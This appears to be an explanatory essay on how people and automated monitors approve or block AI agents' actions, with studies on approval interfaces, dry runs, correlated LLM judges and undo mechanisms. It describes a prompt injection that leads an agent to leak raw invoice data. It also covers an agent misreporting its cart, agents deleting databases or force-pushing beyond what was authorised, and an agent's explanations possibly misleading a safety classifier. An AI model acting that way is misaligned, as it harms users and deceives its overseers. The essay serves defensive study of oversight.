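In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. An approver would have to know how the agent made the file to see anything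 wrong.

Twenty people used each of four interfaces. The first and most basic gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the action's consequence.

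| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description. People with the log had more facts but also took more than twice as long over each decision, so the study can't separate the effects of the extra facts and the extra time.

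The log and the consequence view are easier to compare, because they contained the same facts. People with the consequence view decided about five seconds faster and approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, against 39 with the log. The difference in approvals may not be real. After adjusting for the task and for differences between participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. If the difference is real, better organisation both saved effort and prevented mistakes. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface.

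The people who saw more also refused more legitimate requests, which matters a lot when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and approvers behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the consequence view would stop about nine more unsafe requests, but it would also block about 57 more legitimate ones and take nearly five more hours, based on the median times. Approvers would probably also grow less alert if they rarely saw an unsafe request.

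### What a consequence statement contains

The consequence view follows four principles. First, it restates the user's intent by quoting "summary totals only" at the top, so the approver doesn't have to remember the instruction. Second, it ties the approval to an exact action by naming the tool, file and recipient, and the system checks again if any of these changes after the review. Third, a consequence statement just above the buttons describes what the action will do. In this example, approval would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. Fourth, the approver can check the statement by opening the two log entries behind it, and the view shows where evidence is missing.

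The approver still has to judge whether the transfer violates the instruction, but she now has both in front of her. When an agent chooses the action, she often has no intention of her own to compare it with, and the quoted instruction can serve instead. If the administrator had told the agent to clear out unused test databases, she could read that instruction above "Deletes the live orders database, last written to four minutes ago" and see the conflict without knowing anything else about "sales".

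A consequence statement needs a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues used software that records the commands the agent actually runs and tracks where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw rows even though its name looks ordinary. In a separate test, the software detected 107 of 120 scripted violations.

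Every statement in the user study was correct, so the participants never had to deal with the software's errors. An approver might trust a reassuring but wrong statement more than a bare command. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and propose a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

### Previews and dry runs

A preview shows what an action would do, as worked out by the tool that will carry it out. Terraform, which Grigorev's agent used, can list what it would create, change or destroy without doing any of it. According to *terraform plan command*, documentation from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, the tool reads the current state of the real infrastructure, compares it with the configuration files and proposes changes to make the two match. The user can save this plan and have Terraform carry out exactly that plan later. Without a saved plan, something may change between the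 preview and the execution, so HashiCorp advises people to recheck the final plan before applying it.

Grigorev's first plan failed in two ways. He explains on alexeyondata that he had let the agent both generate and apply the plan, so he didn't review the list before Terraform began to build. The state file was also missing. HashiCorp's *Manage resources in Terraform state* explains that Terraform needs this file to match the configuration to real resources. The plan therefore correctly described what Terraform was about to do, but it was based on the false premise that nothing existed yet. A preview of the later `terraform destroy` would have been accurate, because by then Grigorev himself held the false premise.

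Users can also weaken a preview without meaning to. Terraform has an option that saves time by skipping the comparison with the real infrastructure, but HashiCorp warns that the resulting plan may be incomplete or incorrect. If an agent chose that option, an approver who looked only at the list of changes might not know.

Some dry runs show less of what a command would do than others. The program `make` can print the commands it would run without running them. In the example from Wu and colleagues, this would reveal that `make clean` deletes the source code, if the deletion appears in the Makefile itself. If the Makefile calls another program that deletes the files, the approver sees only that program's name. A more thorough method is to run the command on a disposable copy of the project and list the files that disappear. This works for files and many databases, but not for a payment to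 a real supplier.

A dialog can also show how much would be lost. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, stores encryption keys, and once it deletes a key, nobody can read the data the key protected. According to AWS, when an administrator schedules a deletion, the warning shows how many of the selected keys were used recently, and a table lists when each was last used. The warning is therefore different for an abandoned key than for one still in use. HTTPie's maintainer got no warning of this kind when he hid his repository.

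Even this fact can mislead, because a key that protects an archive of tax records may be essential even if nobody has used it for eleven months. The person approving also has to read the number, and apparently nobody read the $196 billion in Citigroup's final confirmation box.

### When the agent writes the summary

Many approvers rely on the agent's own description of its work. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* used an agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries through a web browser. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

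Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that spells out requirements and assumptions and links each one to the relevant screenshot. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both this interface and a standard one to check an agent's answers, half of which were wrong.

People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the standard one. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the standard one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the two extra correct judgments came from accepting more right answers, not from catching more errors. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard one.

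With only twelve people, the true rise in confidence could be very small or much larger. A plausible explanation for the rise is that the interface put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent thought it had met, even when the agent was wrong. Someone looking for reassurance could find a column of check marks, all based on the judgment of the same agent that had made the error. In an earlier round of the research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

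In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence view than with the log. The two studies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but it seems important that Hossain and colleagues drew their statements from recorded events, while the check marks repeated the agent's own conclusions. An approver who sees "backup exists: ✓" should be able to find out whether this came from the backup system or the agent.

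### Checks that don't share the false belief

Another reviewer can catch what the approver misses, but not if both share the same mistaken belief, as Citibank's three employees did when they accidentally paid off Revlon's loans. So the second reviewer needs a way to check the facts without relying on the approver.

In hospitals, second checks easily lose their independence. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk drugs before giving them. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the answer for herself, and primed if she already knows what the first nurse concluded. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of this practice. In evidence it discusses, nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required double-checks but did only about 1 percent fully independently, and the primed checks brought no significant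 benefit. It also cites an earlier review that found too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one.

Lack of time and staff partly explains this, and so does familiarity. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations in children's wards, calls the primed checks "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is sensible if the dose was right on Wednesday, but if it wasn't, every later check that relies on Wednesday's will repeat the error.

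When a colleague gets an agent's request with "looks fine to me" attached, her check is primed by that opinion. To check independently, she would start from the user's instruction, look up for herself what "sales" contains, and decide before seeing anyone else's answer. That takes at least as long as the original review, so a team probably has time for it only when an action is rare and serious.

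Automated reviewers are cheap enough to run on everything, and designers can control what information they receive. The classifier that blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations because an agent might use them to mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming to own what it is trying to delete. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and tool output, the classifier became worse at catching agents that overstepped.

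This also hides useful facts. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier one such fact, the repository's current status, before a git command that could discard uncommitted work. Because the status comes from the repository itself, it can contradict what the agent believes.

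In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The user could have settled this immediately, because she knows what she meant even if she can't interpret the command. So it may work best to have software judge what a command does, and to ask the user whether she wants that result.

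Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this in a panel of nine models. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *k* judges are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

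effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · ρ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. These judges were models labelling text, and the correlation could be higher or lower for a panel that reviews commands.

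Using models from different developers should lower the correlation, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer also needs an outside reference, such as a specification of what the code should do. Otherwise it can only compare the code with itself. The monitoring software of Hossain and colleagues provides some evidence for this. When it had the user's restrictions, it detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps and raised 5 false alerts in 120 harmless cases. Without the restrictions, it detected 30 of the violations and raised 15 false alerts.

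That software can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions, this cut the unsafe actions one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and another's from 58 to 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The software applies rules to recorded events and doesn't consult a language model, so it is unlikely to share an agent's misreading of a request. But it depends heavily on the record. When researchers removed part of the record and the software blocked everything it couldn't assess, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7 percent.

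### Leaving time for the outcome

People often discover a mistake only from its outcome, so it helps if the outcome isn't final. Let *r* be the share of harmful approved actions that somebody notices and fully reverses in time. Then:

share with lasting harm = share approved · (1 − *r*)

Anthropic's testers approved about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. If people could notice and reverse 80 percent of those approved, only about 17 would do lasting harm, even if approvers got no better at reading requests. If nothing could be reversed, approvers would have to refuse 83 of every 100 to limit lasting harm to the same level.

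Soft deletion, in which the system hides a deleted item but keeps it for a while, is one way to raise *r*. Google Cloud's *soft delete* describes a version for stored files that is on by default. It keeps deleted or overwritten files for seven days, during which nobody can delete them permanently. However, Google Cloud can't use it to restore anything if the owner deletes the entire project.

Delayed deletion can also test the belief behind a request. When an administrator schedules the deletion of an encryption key, the key stops working immediately, but Amazon keeps it for 7 to 30 days. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how to get a notification if anyone tries to use the key during that time, and advises the administrator to reconsider if so. Someone who wrongly thinks a key is abandoned therefore finds out that a program still needs it while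 she can still cancel the deletion. The notification may come late, because scheduling the deletion may not immediately affect existing data keys, which are the working keys that the main key protects.

The length of the delay matters too. Suppose a program needs a resource at regular intervals, and someone deletes the resource at a random point between two uses. The chance that the program will need it during the delay is the length of the delay divided by the interval, up to 100 percent.

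| How often the program needs it | 2-day wait | 7-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| Every 365 days | 1% | 2% | 8% |

Railway's 48 hours are plenty for a database that customers use all day, but would usually be too short for one that accountants open at the end of each month. People are most likely to mistake something for abandoned when nobody has used it for a while, which is also when the consequences take longest to appear.

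### When undo doesn't restore everything

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person who wants it back can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. Grigorev's recovery failed the second condition because he had to wait a day for Amazon's engineers.

Restoring the earlier state can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer change it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's changes every time. A program that merged the versions could keep those changes if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but when both had edited the same line, it had to leave the decision to a person. A longer undo period therefore gives people more time to notice a mistake, but they can also do more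 work that depends on it before they notice.

Experts can disagree about whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's register sorts 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, he agreed with 75 and placed 67 in a less reversible class. So a request labeled only "can be undone" may reassure an approver more than it should. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback dialog that shows which steps the system would restore and marks the effects it can't reverse.

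Rollback mechanisms still seem to be uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found one in only 27 of 435 works.

Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared with the database, so he now keeps others that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to check that the backup works. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, but acknowledges that a command can switch it off. An agent with the right access could run that command, so deletion protection is a form of friction. A backup the agent can't touch survives even if everyone involved is mistaken.

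### Actions that nobody can take back

Some actions can be only partly repaired. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives the examples of cancelling a ticket for a fee and sending a correction after an email. The recipient has still read the original email. If an agent publishes a password, its owner can change it but can't undo whatever someone did with it in the meantime. Patients whose medical records are published can't replace them the way the owner can replace a password.

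A delay is less useful for disclosures than for deletions. Holding an email for ten minutes gives the sender time to notice a wrong address, but it doesn't help her discover that the attachment contains something it shouldn't unless she opens it again. The recipient hasn't seen the attachment yet, so nothing has gone wrong that could alert her. Amazon can disable a key before deleting it, so that a program that needs the key fails while the key still exists. A disclosure can't be tested this way, because once the auditor has read the invoice rows, that can't be undone.

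For these actions, nearly all the protection has to come from checks made beforehand. Asking approvers only about what they can't reverse may not reduce the number of requests enough for them to read each one properly. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and counted how often different rules would have paused the agent. A simple rule that paused before changes but not before reads would have paused it 1,895 times. Their own rule, which takes reversibility into account, would have paused it 1,904 times. A rule limited to high-severity actions cut this to 1,087, but it would have paused only 9 of 29 other runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action.

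Their own rule paused all 29, partly because it treated anything that could send data out as irreversible once the agent had read some data, unless every destination was on an approved list. Such a list can stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending report.csv, because the user had approved the auditor.
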